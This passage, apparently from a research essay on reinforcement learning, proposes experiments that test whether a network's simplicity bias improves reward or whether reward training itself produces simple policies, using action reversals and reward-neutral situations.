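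Mingard and colleagues varied both the network's bias and the complexity of the target, so they could tell where simplicity helps. Lee and colleagues varied the network but didn't systematically vary the complexity of the best policy. An experiment testing where simplicity increases reward would need to vary both.

One way is to take an ordinary control task and reverse the effect of the agent's actions in a fixed, randomly chosen set of situations. The agent can see which situation it is in and can cancel each reversal by reversing its own action, so the best possible return is unchanged. But the best policy takes longer to describe, because it has to include the list of reversals. We could then train two networks on reward alone, one with a strong simplicity bias and one with a weak bias, matched for size and training stability. We would repeat this with more and more reversals and compare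 the networks' returns in situations they hadn't met in training.

If a preference for simplicity raises reward whatever the task, the strongly biased network should keep its lead at every level. If simplicity and reward are only correlated, its lead should shrink as the reversals increase, and it might fall behind. The extreme case needs no experiment, because if the correct action in every situation depends on a separate coin flip, no learner can do better than chance in situations it hasn't met. We don't know how much of the gain from designs like SimBa depends on ordinary tasks having simple solutions.

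A further measurement would test whether reward training itself produces simplicity. We could add situations in which every action leads to the same reward and the same next state. Policies that differ only in those situations would earn the same return, so reward couldn't favour one over another, just as data can't change the odds between hypotheses that fit equally well. If the trained agent still behaved simply in those situations, the preference must have come from the network or the training algorithm. Repeating the test with the weakly biased network would help show which.
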